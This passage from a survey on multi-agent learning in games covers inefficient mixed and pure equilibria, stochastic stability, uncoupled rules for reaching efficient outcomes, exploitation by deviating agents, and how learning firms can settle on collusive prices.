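| **Heads** | 5, 3 | −1, 5 |
| **Tails** | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |

The bonus doesn't change how the players learn. If the column player shows heads, the row player gets 5 from heads and 3 from tails, a difference of 2, just as in the original game. A smoothed best response depends only on this difference, so the even mix is still the only equilibrium and still uniformly stable. It pays each player 2 on average, but both would do better if they both showed heads, which would pay the row player 5 and the column player 3.

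A much smaller bonus would also make the equilibrium inefficient. At a mixed equilibrium, a player loses nothing by changing its own mix slightly while the other player's mix stays fixed. If each player can help the other by shifting its mix in some direction, both gain when they make small shifts in those directions together. A fully mixed equilibrium of a two-player game can therefore be weakly Pareto optimal in actual payoffs only if at least one player's equilibrium mix gives it the same payoff whatever the other does. Ordinary matching pennies has this property, but hardly any game outside the zero-sum family does.

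Moulin and Vial's result still holds in the modified game. Any mediator's scheme that both players would join gives each player exactly 2 on average. If a mediator always recommended heads to both, the column player would not join, because they could get 5 instead of 3 by showing tails.

The same freedom to shift payoffs affects the price of anarchy, a standard measure of inefficiency equal to the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In congestion games, users choose between shared resources such as roads or machines. The ratio is at most 5/2 if each resource's cost is a linear function of its number of users and neither coefficient is negative. Piliouras and colleagues show that the ratio has no upper limit if costs only have to be positive and rising. They give the example of a machine that takes one second for the first task and two for each later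 one, or 2x − 1 seconds for x tasks. Even in games with two agents and two strategies, payoff shifts that leave learning unchanged can make the ratio arbitrarily large.

Payoffs of this kind are common in markets. A shop gains when its rival raises prices, even if its own price stays the same. In Lee's four-seller market, a seller that stays at the Nash price of 1.33 would earn about 0.27 instead of 0.08 if the other three moved to the joint-monopoly price.

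### Pricing games

Theorem 1 does not apply to Lee's market or to standard logit pricing games in general. Their equilibria are pure, since each seller has a single best price given the others' prices.

Hal Varian's 1980 model of sales is a pricing game with a mixed equilibrium. In a version with two sellers and no costs, a quarter of the buyers are loyal to each seller, the other half buy from whichever is cheaper, and nobody will pay more than 1. The game has no pure equilibrium, because each seller wants to undercut the other until prices get so low that it would rather charge its loyal buyers 1. In the mixed equilibrium, prices range from 1/3 to 1 and each seller earns 1/4 on average, which is what it could get from its loyal buyers alone. If both always charged 1, each would earn 1/2. Every buyer buys in either case, so total welfare is the same and the sellers' gain would equal the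 buyers' loss.

The equilibrium also fails the strategic test. Suppose both sellers change their price distributions in the same way, and let D(p) be the change in the probability that a seller charges more than p. Each seller's strategic payoff is then

¼ ∫ D(p)² dp,

which is positive for any change at all. In a version with finitely many prices, it follows from Theorem 1 that the mixed equilibrium is not locally uniformly stable. The same calculation shows that two sellers with the same smoothing penalty will leave it once β is small enough, whichever penalty they share. For this model at least, the theorem gives no reason to expect independent learners to settle on a price distribution that is efficient for the sellers.

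### Play that never settles

Learners that leave a mixed equilibrium may never reach another one. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces this finding to Lloyd Shapley, who in 1964 found a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play fails to converge. Whether this is bad for the players depends on the payoffs they earn as they keep changing strategies.

Many results concern no-regret learners, whose long-run average payoff is at least what the best fixed action would have earned against the same opponents. In zero-sum and rescaled zero-sum games, many such learners circle the equilibrium forever if nothing damps their movement. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) shows that this happens even if each player uses a different smoothing penalty. In the modified matching pennies, the long-run record of no-regret play meets the same condition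 as a mediator's scheme, so these learners also average 2 each and miss the gain from both playing heads.

In other games, cycling gives players higher payoffs than equilibrium does. In *Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (2011), Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues study three players in a circle, each of whom wants to differ from the player before them. A player gets nothing for matching, 1 for showing heads against tails, and M for showing tails against heads. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/(M + 1) and gets an average of M/(M + 1). With M = 9, the three players' average payoffs add up to 2.7.

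The learners in the model follow replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. For M of at least 7, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that play approaches a cycle through six pure outcomes unless all three players start with the same mix. Total welfare approaches M + 1, the highest possible. The proof shows that welfare rises whenever it is at or below its equilibrium level, except at the equilibrium itself, so play can't stay in the inefficient region. But the gains are uneven at each outcome. When M = 9, total welfare approaches 10, and the players get 9, 1 and 0 in an order that changes from one outcome to the next, so one player is always doing worse than at equilibrium.

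Ligett and Piliouras (2011) note that natural no-regret dynamics can sometimes achieve higher welfare than the best Nash equilibrium, although in the worst case no-regret learning does no better than the worst one. Czechowski and Piliouras (2021), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, extend the welfare result to any number of players arranged in a circle, each with two actions. If the payoffs meet a condition that still holds after small changes to them, average total welfare is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium, whether or not play settles. In their simulation with five players and M = 3, total welfare is 3.75 at the equilibrium and 8 on the cycle.

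Their proof uses the fact that the mixed equilibrium in these games gives each player only what it could guarantee itself against any opponents. A no-regret learner always averages at least that much. The same reasoning applies to Varian's sellers, who can each guarantee themselves 1/4 by charging 1. No-regret sellers who keep changing their prices therefore earn at least as much as at equilibrium, and buyers pay at least as much.

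Anagnostides and colleagues prove a result for optimistic mirror descent, in which players expect the next round's payoffs to resemble the last round's. With suitable penalties and learning rates, play either comes close to a Nash equilibrium at some point or achieves an average welfare above a worst-case guarantee, the robust price of anarchy. This margin grows the further play stays from equilibrium. However, the guarantee may be well below the welfare at the game's equilibria.

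Play that does not settle can also be far worse than equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues analyse large populations of drivers whose delay on a road grows with the p-th power of its traffic. With two identical roads, the best outcome is an even split. If drivers respond too strongly to the latest delays, they can all swing from one road to the other together, and each is delayed 2^p times as long as under an even split, or 16 times as long for p = 4. Small enough learning rates prevent this but also make drivers slow to respond to any delay.

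So and Ma leave open whether some independent learning rule always moves away from bad mixed equilibria in a way that benefits every player, at least for a while. With two players and two actions each, simple gradient learning does this for strategic payoffs. When a and b have the same sign, the strategic payoffs a·x₁·x₂ and b·x₁·x₂ both rise at every moment as each player follows its own gradient. Actual payoffs can still fall. Suppose two players in a stag hunt each start with slightly less than a 3/4 chance of hunting stag. As they become more likely to hunt hare, each player's strategic payoff rises, but its actual payoff drops from about 3 to 2.44 before recovering to 3 once both hunt hare.

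## How learners lock into inefficient pure equilibria

Independent learners are more likely to stay at a strict equilibrium, such as both hunters going for the hare in the stag hunt, than at a mixed one, even when another outcome would be better for every player.

### Why only strict equilibria attract regularised learners

Most of the results concern follow-the-regularised-leader, a family of no-regret rules. Each player scores every action by the total payoff that action would have earned so far, then plays the mixed strategy that maximises expected score minus a smoothing penalty. With the entropy penalty, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.

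So and Ma's smoothed learners gradually give less weight to the past, which lets them settle near some mixed equilibria. When scores instead keep the past at full weight, an action that stays ahead keeps extending its lead. The penalty stays the same size, so the player randomises less and less.

*No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in almost all games, only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under these rules in continuous time. Earlier work had already shown that strict equilibria are stable. The 2020 proof relies on the fact that a player's scores change at a rate that depends on the others' strategies and not on its own scores, so a set of possible starting scores keeps its volume as play goes on. A fully mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract all nearby play, because the set would have to shrink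 to a point, at least when measured by the differences between scores. This argument does not rule out strict equilibria, because they lie infinitely far away in the space of scores. A hunter's probability of hunting hare approaches one only as hare's lead over stag grows without limit, so strategies can converge while scores do not.

Real learners move in discrete rounds and often see only the payoff from their own action. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, proved that the result still holds under these conditions. If learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with probability as close to one as desired if and only if it is strict. Giving players less information therefore doesn't change which equilibria are stable.

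Near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns clearly more than any alternative, so play moves towards the equilibrium on average, and the accumulated noise probably stays small. Near a mixed equilibrium, the actions in use are equally good on average, but a player may observe quite different payoffs for two of them in any one round. Its response then moves play out of a small enough neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

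Learners can also get trapped in a set of outcomes without settling on any one of them. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) proves that a set made up of some actions for each player attracts regularised learners if and only if it is closed under better replies, meaning that a player always loses by stepping outside it while the others stay inside. In the version of matching pennies with an option to cooperate, for example, heads and tails form a closed set, so learners who start close to it never move to cooperation.

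None of these conditions involves efficiency. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by switching alone, whereas its efficiency depends on what the players could get by switching together. The prisoner's dilemma has no efficient equilibrium. If each round's payoffs enter the scores with a weight of 0.1, a player who starts by cooperating half the time will cooperate less than 1 percent of the time after 46 rounds. Cooperation is a dominated strategy, and Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2010) show in *The emergence of rational behavior in the presence of stochastic perturbations* that players who use exponential learning eventually abandon such strategies, however large the random disturbances to their payoffs are.

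Lock-in can be good for people outside the game. The Nash equilibrium of Lee's four-seller market is strict. If it stayed strict when the sellers chose from a finite list of prices, regularised learners who started near the Nash price would stay there, which would benefit the buyers.

### A stag hunt with logit learners

In the stag hunt, learners may miss the efficient equilibrium. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 3. If both hunters use exponential weights with very small learning rates and start from a uniformly random pair of mixed strategies, they end up hunting stag only about 16 percent of the time.

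Logit learners with a fixed β may have even less chance of reaching stag. If both hunt stag with probability x, stag earns 4x − 3 more than hare on average, and play rests where

x = 1 / (1 + exp((3 − 4x)/β)).

The table lists the solutions. The tipping point is an unstable solution. Above it, the hunters move towards the stag rest point, and below it, towards the hare rest point.

| β | Chance of stag at the hare rest point | Tipping point | Chance of stag at the stag rest point |
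|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.78 | 0.99995 |
| 0.25 | 0.000006 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.06 | none | none |

The tipping point and the stag rest point meet and vanish when β reaches about 0.279. Above this value, each hunter's occasional hare hunting gives the other enough reason to hunt hare more often, which in turn leads the first to do the same. Wang's general theorem guarantees a single rest point for this game only when β is above 1, but the stag rest point disappears at a much lower β.

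Suppose the hunters are at the stag rest point with β = 0.25, where each averages a payoff of 3.86. They raise β to 1 to explore, and each round they move a tenth of the way towards their smoothed best response. After five rounds, their chance of hunting stag has fallen from 97 to 84 percent, which is below the tipping point for β = 0.25. If they then lower β back to 0.25, they continue towards hare and end up with 3.00 each. If they had stopped exploring after four rounds, they would have returned to stag.

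Economists and physicists call this kind of dependence on past settings hysteresis. In this game it works in only one direction, since no schedule of raising and lowering β can bring the hunters back from hare to stag. If both hunters go for the stag less than half the time, each one's smoothed best response is also to do so less than half the time, whatever the value of β, and the tipping point is never below 3/4.

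If one hunter keeps β at 0.25 and the other raises it above about 0.31 for long enough, both end up hunting hare. Misread actions have a similar effect. *Distributed Learning over Noisy Communication Networks* (Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) shows that in games where agents want to match their neighbours, unreliable links between agents have exactly the same effect as a larger β, provided the agents average over the errors. In the stag hunt with β = 0.25, the stag rest point disappears if the hunters misread just 3 percent of each other's actions.

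In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) explain such jumps with catastrophe theory, which studies how small changes in a parameter can cause sudden changes in a system. They analyse a continuous-time version of Q-learning for games without a changing state. They plot its rest points, which are the same as those of logit learning, against both agents' exploration rates. For the stag hunt, the surface has two disconnected pieces, and learners who fall off the upper piece cannot return to it by exploring less.

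The learners settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium. To find it in a two-by-two coordination game, take each equilibrium and multiply the losses the two players would each suffer if they switched while the other stayed put. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter loses 1 by switching from stag to hare while the partner hunts stag, and 3 by switching from hare to stag while the partner hunts hare. The products are 1 for stag and 9 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. Stag is payoff-dominant, meaning that both players get more there than at the other equilibrium. In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is the one that does better against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Here hare earns 3 on average and stag earns 2.

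Exploration can also help learners escape inefficient equilibria. One of Leonardos and Piliouras's games has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 1 and another that gives them 1.5 and 1.8. The better equilibrium is also risk-dominant, so enough exploration moves learners to it permanently. In a simulated game with ten actions per player, learners started from 100 different points and at first stopped at various local optima. After a period of heavy exploration, all of them reached the best outcome. In the battle of the sexes, a coordination game whose players prefer different equilibria, the result depends on how much each player explores and when.

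The gains and losses from exploring can be arbitrarily large relative to the payoffs. Suppose two hunters get 100 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 99.5. Hare is risk-dominant because a hunter who switches alone loses only 0.5 when both were hunting stag, but loses 1 when both were hunting hare. A period of heavy exploration can then move both hunters from stag to hare and permanently reduce each one's payoff by 99 percent.

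### Selection under rare mistakes

If agents keep making occasional mistakes, they will eventually leave any equilibrium, even a strict one. An outcome is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time agents spend playing it stays above zero as the mistake rate approaches zero. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed this approach to choosing between equilibria in 1993.

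Suppose 20 agents meet at random to play the stag hunt, where hunting stag is worthwhile only if at least three quarters of the others do it. One agent at a time revises its action, choosing a best response except for a mistake with small probability ε. Moving from all hare to all stag requires 15 agents to switch by mistake before best responses undo the mistakes, while the opposite move requires only 5. As ε shrinks, the time spent at stag relative to hare falls like ε^10, so only hare is stochastically stable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this selection of risk-dominant over payoff-dominant equilibria among the known failures of noisy independent learning.

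In log-linear learning, which the economist Lawrence Blume introduced to game theory, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. One randomly chosen player at a time revises its action and plays a logit response to the others' current actions. The long-run result is easy to calculate in an exact potential game. In such a game, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches alone. The long-run probability of each outcome is then proportional to

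exp(potential/β).

The stag hunt's potential is 3 when both players hunt hare, 1 when both hunt stag and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, both hunt hare 81 percent of the time and both hunt stag 11 percent of the time. As β falls to zero, the share of time that both hunt hare approaches 100 percent. The potential is higher when both hunt hare because a player loses more by switching alone from hare than from stag. It does not reflect the extra payoff of 1 that each player would get if both hunted stag.

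This rule for predicting the outcome is fragile. *The logit-response dynamics* (Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, 2010) found that log-linear learning need not select the outcome with the highest potential if the game is not an exact potential game. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer later called the rule a knife-edge result. The following game, in which two firms each choose between a new technical standard and an old one, shows how the rule can fail.

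| | New | Old |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 6, 6 | 1, 1 |
| **Old** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The new standard is payoff-dominant. It is also risk-dominant, since the product of the two firms' losses from deviating is 1 × 5 = 5 at New and 2 × 2 = 4 at Old. But the row firm loses only 1 if it leaves New by mistake, and the column firm's best response is then to follow. At Old, whichever firm leaves first by mistake loses 2. Log-linear learners with a small β therefore spend almost all their time at Old. A logit response depends on the absolute size of a loss, so one player with little at stake can undo an equilibrium that matters a great deal to the other. Okada and Tercieux (2012), in *Log-linear dynamics and local potential*, examined this sensitivity to payoff size and proposed a modified rule for two-by-two games.

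*Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) shows that when a game differs only slightly from a potential game, its stochastically stable outcomes lie in sets of approximate equilibria.

The outcome also depends on whether agents revise one at a time. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) points out that under other revision schedules, stochastically stable outcomes need not even be Nash equilibria. Suppose two players each get 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. If one randomly chosen player revises at each step and β is small, they match nearly all the time. If both revise at every step, each responds to the other's previous action, and in the long run they fail to match half the time for any β.

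### How long a convention lasts

Stochastic stability describes an unlimited horizon, and agents may need a very long time to get from one equilibrium to another. Take two log-linear learners in the stag hunt and count each revision by either of them as one step. The average waiting times are:

| β | From both hunting stag to both hunting hare | From both hunting hare to both hunting stag |
|---|---|---|
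| 1 | 9 steps | 51 steps |
| 0.25 | 110 steps | 330,000 steps |
| 0.1 | 44,000 steps | 21 trillion steps |

For small β, the waiting times grow like exp(1/β) and exp(3/β). Each exponent is the loss from a single mistake divided by β, because after one player's mistake the other is about as likely to follow as the first is to switch back. With 20 agents matched at random, the exponents become 3/β and 24/β, so a larger population keeps either convention for longer.

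In *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011) study this kind of long-lasting but temporary behaviour, which they call metastability. It can preserve good conventions as well as bad ones. If one of the two hunters revised each day, a pair with β = 0.1 would keep hunting stag for about 120 years on average, even though stag is not stochastically stable. With β = 0.25, the average falls to less than four months. For agents that make few mistakes, the starting point therefore predicts behaviour over any practical period better than stochastic stability does.

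The waiting times also explain an apparent conflict with the logit calculation, in which hunters at β = 0.25 could stay at the stag rest point forever. Those hunters respond to each other's probabilities, so one unlucky draw has no effect. But log-linear learners respond to the action their partner has just taken, so a single mistake can be enough to stop them from hunting stag.

### Risk attitudes

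The calculations so far assume that agents care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, let them value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/r) · log E[exp(rR)],

where E is the average over possible opponents. When r is close to zero, this is the average payoff plus r/2 times the variance. A positive r describes agents who seek risk, and a negative r describes agents who avoid it.

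Mohammadi and colleagues prove that, in a large population playing a symmetric coordination game, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Sufficiently risk-averse agents select the maximin equilibrium, whose action has the better worst case. In the stag hunt, hare is the maximin choice because it guarantees a payoff of 3. If the same equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and maximin, agents select it whatever their attitude to risk.

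Their formula for best responses with occasional mistakes says that hunting stag becomes worthwhile when the share of stag hunters exceeds

(exp(3r) − 1) / (exp(4r) − 1).

This threshold is 3/4 for risk-neutral agents and falls as r rises. Stag becomes stochastically stable when the threshold drops below one half, which happens at r ≈ 0.61. At that r, an agent values an even chance of 4 or 0, which pays 2 on average, as highly as a certain 3. Under logit choice, r must exceed about 0.90 for stag to be stochastically stable, and an agent at that level values the same gamble at about 3.26. Agents therefore need a strong taste for risk before they select stag.

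These thresholds assume that all agents share the same risk attitude. If an owner makes only its own agent risk-seeking, that agent may hunt stag alone and get nothing. Mohammadi and colleagues also study two populations with different attitudes, but the general case under logit choice remains open. Designers can instead change the learning rule. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) derives conditions under which agents that compare each payoff with an aspiration level reach efficient equilibria.

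## Learning rules designed to reach efficient outcomes

Whether independent agents get locked in depends on their learning rule, and engineers have designed rules that avoid lock-in. One motive is wind power. Each turbine in a wind farm slows the wind that reaches the turbines behind it, so turbines that each maximise their own output can reduce the total. Engineers can't calculate the best joint setting because they lack accurate models of how the turbines affect one another. They want each turbine to follow a rule that uses only its own past settings and output but still leads to the highest total. Game theorists call a rule that uses only this information completely uncoupled. This is stricter than independence, which allows an agent to watch what the others do.

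### Choosing the best equilibrium

In *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, Pradelski and Young (2010) give each agent a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood. A content agent usually repeats its benchmark action but tries another with a small probability ε. If the new action pays more, the agent may adopt it, and is more likely to do so when the gain is larger. If the agent's payoff drops when it hasn't experimented, it becomes watchful, then discontent if the payoff is still lower in the next round. If the payoff rises instead, the agent becomes hopeful and raises its benchmark payoff if the improvement lasts. A discontent agent picks actions at random and is more likely to settle on one that pays well.

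Pradelski and Young prove that if a game is interdependent and has at least one pure Nash equilibrium, only the pure equilibria with the highest total payoff are stochastically stable, so agents spend almost all their time there when ε is small. A game is interdependent if, at every outcome, any group that leaves out at least one agent can change some outsider's payoff by acting differently.

The proof compares how easily play leaves and enters each equilibrium. Leaving any equilibrium takes two experiments, because a single experiment doesn't raise an agent's payoff and the other agents wait a round before they react. How much an agent loses by a mistake therefore makes no difference, unlike in log-linear learning. Once all the agents are discontent, they are most likely to settle together where their total payoff is highest. In the game with two technical standards, this rule selects the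 new standard, which gives each agent a payoff of 6, while log-linear learners select the old one.

If a game has no pure equilibrium, the rule selects the outcome that best balances a high total payoff against a low temptation to deviate. In the version of matching pennies where each player gets a bonus of 4 when the opponent plays heads, the temptation is the same at all four outcomes, since one player can always gain 2 by switching. The rule therefore selects the outcome with the highest total payoff, which is heads for both players and pays 5 and 3. Smoothed best-response learners get 2 each.

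These results are consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem because the agents never settle permanently. They keep leaving the selected outcome but spend only a small share of their time away from it.

### Reaching outcomes that are not equilibria

In the prisoner's dilemma, Pradelski and Young's rule selects mutual defection, the only pure equilibrium. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) presents a simpler rule that selects the outcome with the highest total payoff, even if it is not an equilibrium.

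Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and agents are either content or discontent. In each round, an agent does the following:

- If it is content, it plays its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another one. The constant c is at least as large as the number of agents.
- If it is discontent, it picks an action at random.
- If a content agent plays its benchmark action and gets its benchmark payoff, nothing changes.
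- Otherwise, the agent takes the action and payoff it has just observed as its new benchmarks. It is then content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the payoff, and discontent if not.

An agent can therefore become discontent even if its payoff has just risen. Suppose two players are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and one tries defecting. The defector gets more, but its partner gets less and almost certainly becomes discontent. The partner then acts at random, which changes the defector's payoff and soon makes the defector discontent too. Both must then search for an outcome that each will accept.

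Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.5 each and mutual defection 0.2 each. If only one player defects, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. When both players are discontent and try one of these outcomes, they both accept it with the following probability:

| Outcome | Total payoff | Probability that both accept |
|---|---|---|
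| Both cooperate | 1.0 | ε^1.0 |
| One defects | 0.8 | ε^1.2 |
| Both defect | 0.4 | ε^1.6 |

Each player's decision depends only on its own payoff, but the chance that both accept is the product of the two probabilities. Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the chance depends on the total payoff. Once both players are content, a single experiment can end any of these outcomes, so they all last about equally long. The players therefore spend most of their time at the outcome they are most likely to accept, and as ε approaches zero, the share of time they spend cooperating approaches 100 percent.

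This reasoning requires interdependence, which the stag hunt from earlier sections lacks. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does, so when both hunt hare, neither can affect the other's payoff. If the payoffs are divided by 5 to fit the required range, applying the method in Marden and colleagues' proof shows that their rule selects hare, because a discontent hunter cannot disturb a contented hare hunter. If a lone hare hunter got 3.1 instead of 3, the game would be interdependent and the rule would select stag.

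Total payoff here includes only the agents' payoffs, not the buyers'. In Lee's four-seller market, every seller's price affects the others' profits, so the game is interdependent. If the sellers used Marden and colleagues' rule with a finite list of prices, they would spend almost all their time near the joint-monopoly price. If the Nash price were still the only pure equilibrium on that list, Pradelski and Young's rule would keep the sellers there, which is much better for buyers.

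### How long it takes

These rules may need an extremely small ε to work well. In Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, ε must be about 0.0000005 for the players to cooperate 90 percent of the time. If c is 2, each content player experiments with probability ε², so the players take about two trillion rounds to leave an outcome, even a bad one.

More agents make this worse, because c must be at least as large as their number. With ten agents and ε = 0.01, play would stay at each outcome for about 10^19 rounds. Pradelski and Young expected that learning time might grow exponentially with the number of players, but noted that researchers had shown this only for rules that converge to equilibrium. *Finite-time convergence to an ϵ-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) gives a finite-time guarantee for potential games, where earlier guarantees were mostly asymptotic.

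*Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) removes some unnecessary searching from Pradelski and Young's approach. Agents stop experimenting when they receive the highest possible payoff. If some outcome gives every agent that payoff, they eventually reach such an outcome and stay there. The paper also adapts the rule to noisy payoffs, which would otherwise keep changing the agents' moods needlessly. In this version, agents repeat each action for many rounds, average the payoffs, and treat similar averages as the same.

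A little communication helps much more. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), each agent broadcasts one bit per round while exploring to show whether it is content. The agents try joint strategies at random, count how often everyone is content with each, and then commit to the one with the highest count. Under mild conditions, the total welfare they lose compared with the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, apart from approximation errors. But they must still sample the joint strategies, and there are about a million of these for 20 agents with two strategies each. The agents are also no longer completely uncoupled, since each reacts to the others' signals.

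### What one deviant can do

Marden and colleagues assume that every agent follows the same rule. Shah and Marden study what happens when a single agent deviates from it.

If one agent deviates from the learning rule by acting at random, the other agents almost never stay content because their payoffs keep changing. All outcomes then occur equally often, so both players in the prisoner's dilemma average a payoff of 0.375 instead of 0.5.

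If the deviant always cooperates, its partner gets 0.5 for cooperating and 0.8 for defecting. The rule leads the partner to defect, so the total payoff falls from 1.0 to 0.8, even though the deviant is choosing the action that the best outcome requires of it.

No completely uncoupled rule can prevent such failures in every interdependent game. Shah and Marden prove this with a game in which a third player always plays B. Player 1 then gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. The best outcome requires player 1 to choose A, because player 2 can then get 0.9. In a second game, player 2 gets nothing from that outcome, so player 1 should choose B. Player 1 observes the same payoffs in both games, so no rule based only on player 1's own experience can make the right choice in both.

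A self-interested agent can also exploit the rule. In a more general version, an agent is content with a new payoff u with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where b is at most 1 and a larger b makes the agent harder to satisfy. The long-run outcome then maximises the sum of payoffs weighted by each agent's b. Suppose player 2 uses b = 1/2 and player 1 switches from 1/2 to 1. Player 1's payoff now counts twice as much as player 2's, so mutual cooperation scores 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, while defection by player 1 alone scores 2 × 0.8 + 0 = 1.6. In the long run, player 1 therefore defects alone, so player 1 gets 0.8 and player 2 gets nothing. This requires player 1's weight to be more than 5/3 of player 2's.

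If player 2 already uses b = 1, player 1 cannot gain enough weight this way. Always defecting would also fail, because player 2 would defect too and both would get 0.2. But Shah and Marden construct a different rule that works. An agent using it abandons outcomes spontaneously, and does so much sooner when its payoff is low. With their example functions and ε = 0.001, player 1 would abandon mutual cooperation after about 5 rounds on average, but one-sided defection only after about 24,000. As ε approaches zero, player 1 gets 0.8 almost all the time.

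They also prove that every completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff in all interdependent games gives some player in some game a reason to abandon it. That player can run the same rule on distorted payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could replace its payoffs of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01. The total payoff would then appear to be 0.52 if both players cooperate and 0.9 if only the distorting player defects. The other player sees only its own payoffs, so it cannot detect the distortion.

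An agent that deviates this way can hurt buyers as well as its rivals. Suppose Lee's sellers could charge up to 3.00, and one used Shah and Marden's exploitative rule while the other three used Marden and colleagues' rule. In the long run, the three would charge 3.00 and sell almost nothing, while the deviating seller would charge about 1.79. By Lee's demand formula, it would earn 0.54 instead of its 0.20 share of the joint-monopoly profit, and consumer surplus would fall from 0.36 to 0.30.

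### Testing beliefs about rivals

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, combine smoothed best responses with occasional exploration. Each player has a belief about the others' strategies and plays a smoothed best response to it for a long stretch of rounds, called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, the player may test the belief against what it has observed. If the test rejects the belief, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player still replaces it with probability

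ε^f(V),

where V is the discounted payoff it expects and f is an increasing function. A player that expects a high payoff is therefore less likely to explore.

Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable outcomes are approximate Nash equilibria that maximise the lowest value of f(V) among the players. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, a 2025 forerunner, has a similar result for normal-form games. A single player's exploration can disrupt everyone's beliefs, so an equilibrium lasts only until its least satisfied player explores. No other approximate equilibrium could make every player better off by that player's own estimate, because its lowest value of f(V) would then be higher.

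This differs from maximising total payoff. If one equilibrium gives two players payoffs of 9 and 1 and another gives them 3 each, Pradelski and Young's rule selects the first, while Wang and Wu's rule selects the second if both players use the same f.

As in Shah and Marden's prisoner's dilemma, a player can gain an advantage by being hard to satisfy. Wang and Wu note that a player whose f gives lower values explores more, which can steer selection towards equilibria where its payoff is higher.

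### When selection produces a cartel

In repeated games, players can base their actions on what happened in recent periods, so they can punish one another. Wang and Wu apply their result to Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. Suppose two firms each have a cost of 1 per unit, the price is 13 minus their total output, and each firm must choose a whole number of units.

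| | Each produces 4 (Nash) | Each produces 3 (joint monopoly) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 5 | 7 |
| Profit per firm | 16 | 18 |
| Consumer surplus | 32 | 18 |
| Total welfare | 64 | 54 |

If one firm raises its output from 3 to 4, it earns 20 in that period instead of 18. But if both firms then produce 4 for two periods, it earns 16 instead of 18 in each. With perfect monitoring, raising output isn't profitable overall if the firm values next period's profit at more than about 62 percent of this period's. Keeping the price high is then an equilibrium, but so is producing 4 forever.

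Wang and Wu's learning rule favours the high-price equilibrium because that equilibrium gives the worse-off firm more. They prove that above-Nash profits are inevitable in the long run if firms are patient enough, remember enough periods and observe one another's output accurately enough. The proof also requires that some combination of outputs gives every firm more profit than a strict Nash equilibrium does, that the firms have the same f, and that the learning parameters are suitable. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to the most they could earn by all producing the same amount. In the example, the two firms together would gain almost 4 and buyers would lose almost 14.

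The guarantee is weaker for firms with different costs. The lowest profit among the firms is guaranteed to exceed the lowest Nash profit, but a firm that does well in the Nash equilibrium could still earn less than its Nash profit.

Longer memory never reduces the lowest profit that firms expect at the selected outcomes, because firms that remember six periods can still use any strategy based on the last five. The old equilibria remain, and new ones may appear. But the number of possible histories grows quickly with memory length. If two firms each have seven possible outputs and observe them perfectly, there are 2,401 histories of two periods and about 282 million of five.

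Wang and Wu's method also requires information and coordination that real firms may lack. Each firm must know how its profit depends on everyone's output. All firms must keep their strategies fixed during the same epochs and repeatedly restart the game from a blank history to collect data. Two shops that bought pricing programs from different vendors would first have to coordinate their learning schedules.

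## What changes when the learners are neural networks

So far, each learner has adjusted its strategy directly. A neural network computes its strategy from a large set of numerical weights, and training adjusts those weights. In policy gradient, a standard training method, each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the agent's expected payoff fastest. This changes the strategy too, but often in a different direction than if the agent had adjusted the probabilities of its actions directly.

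### From weights to strategies

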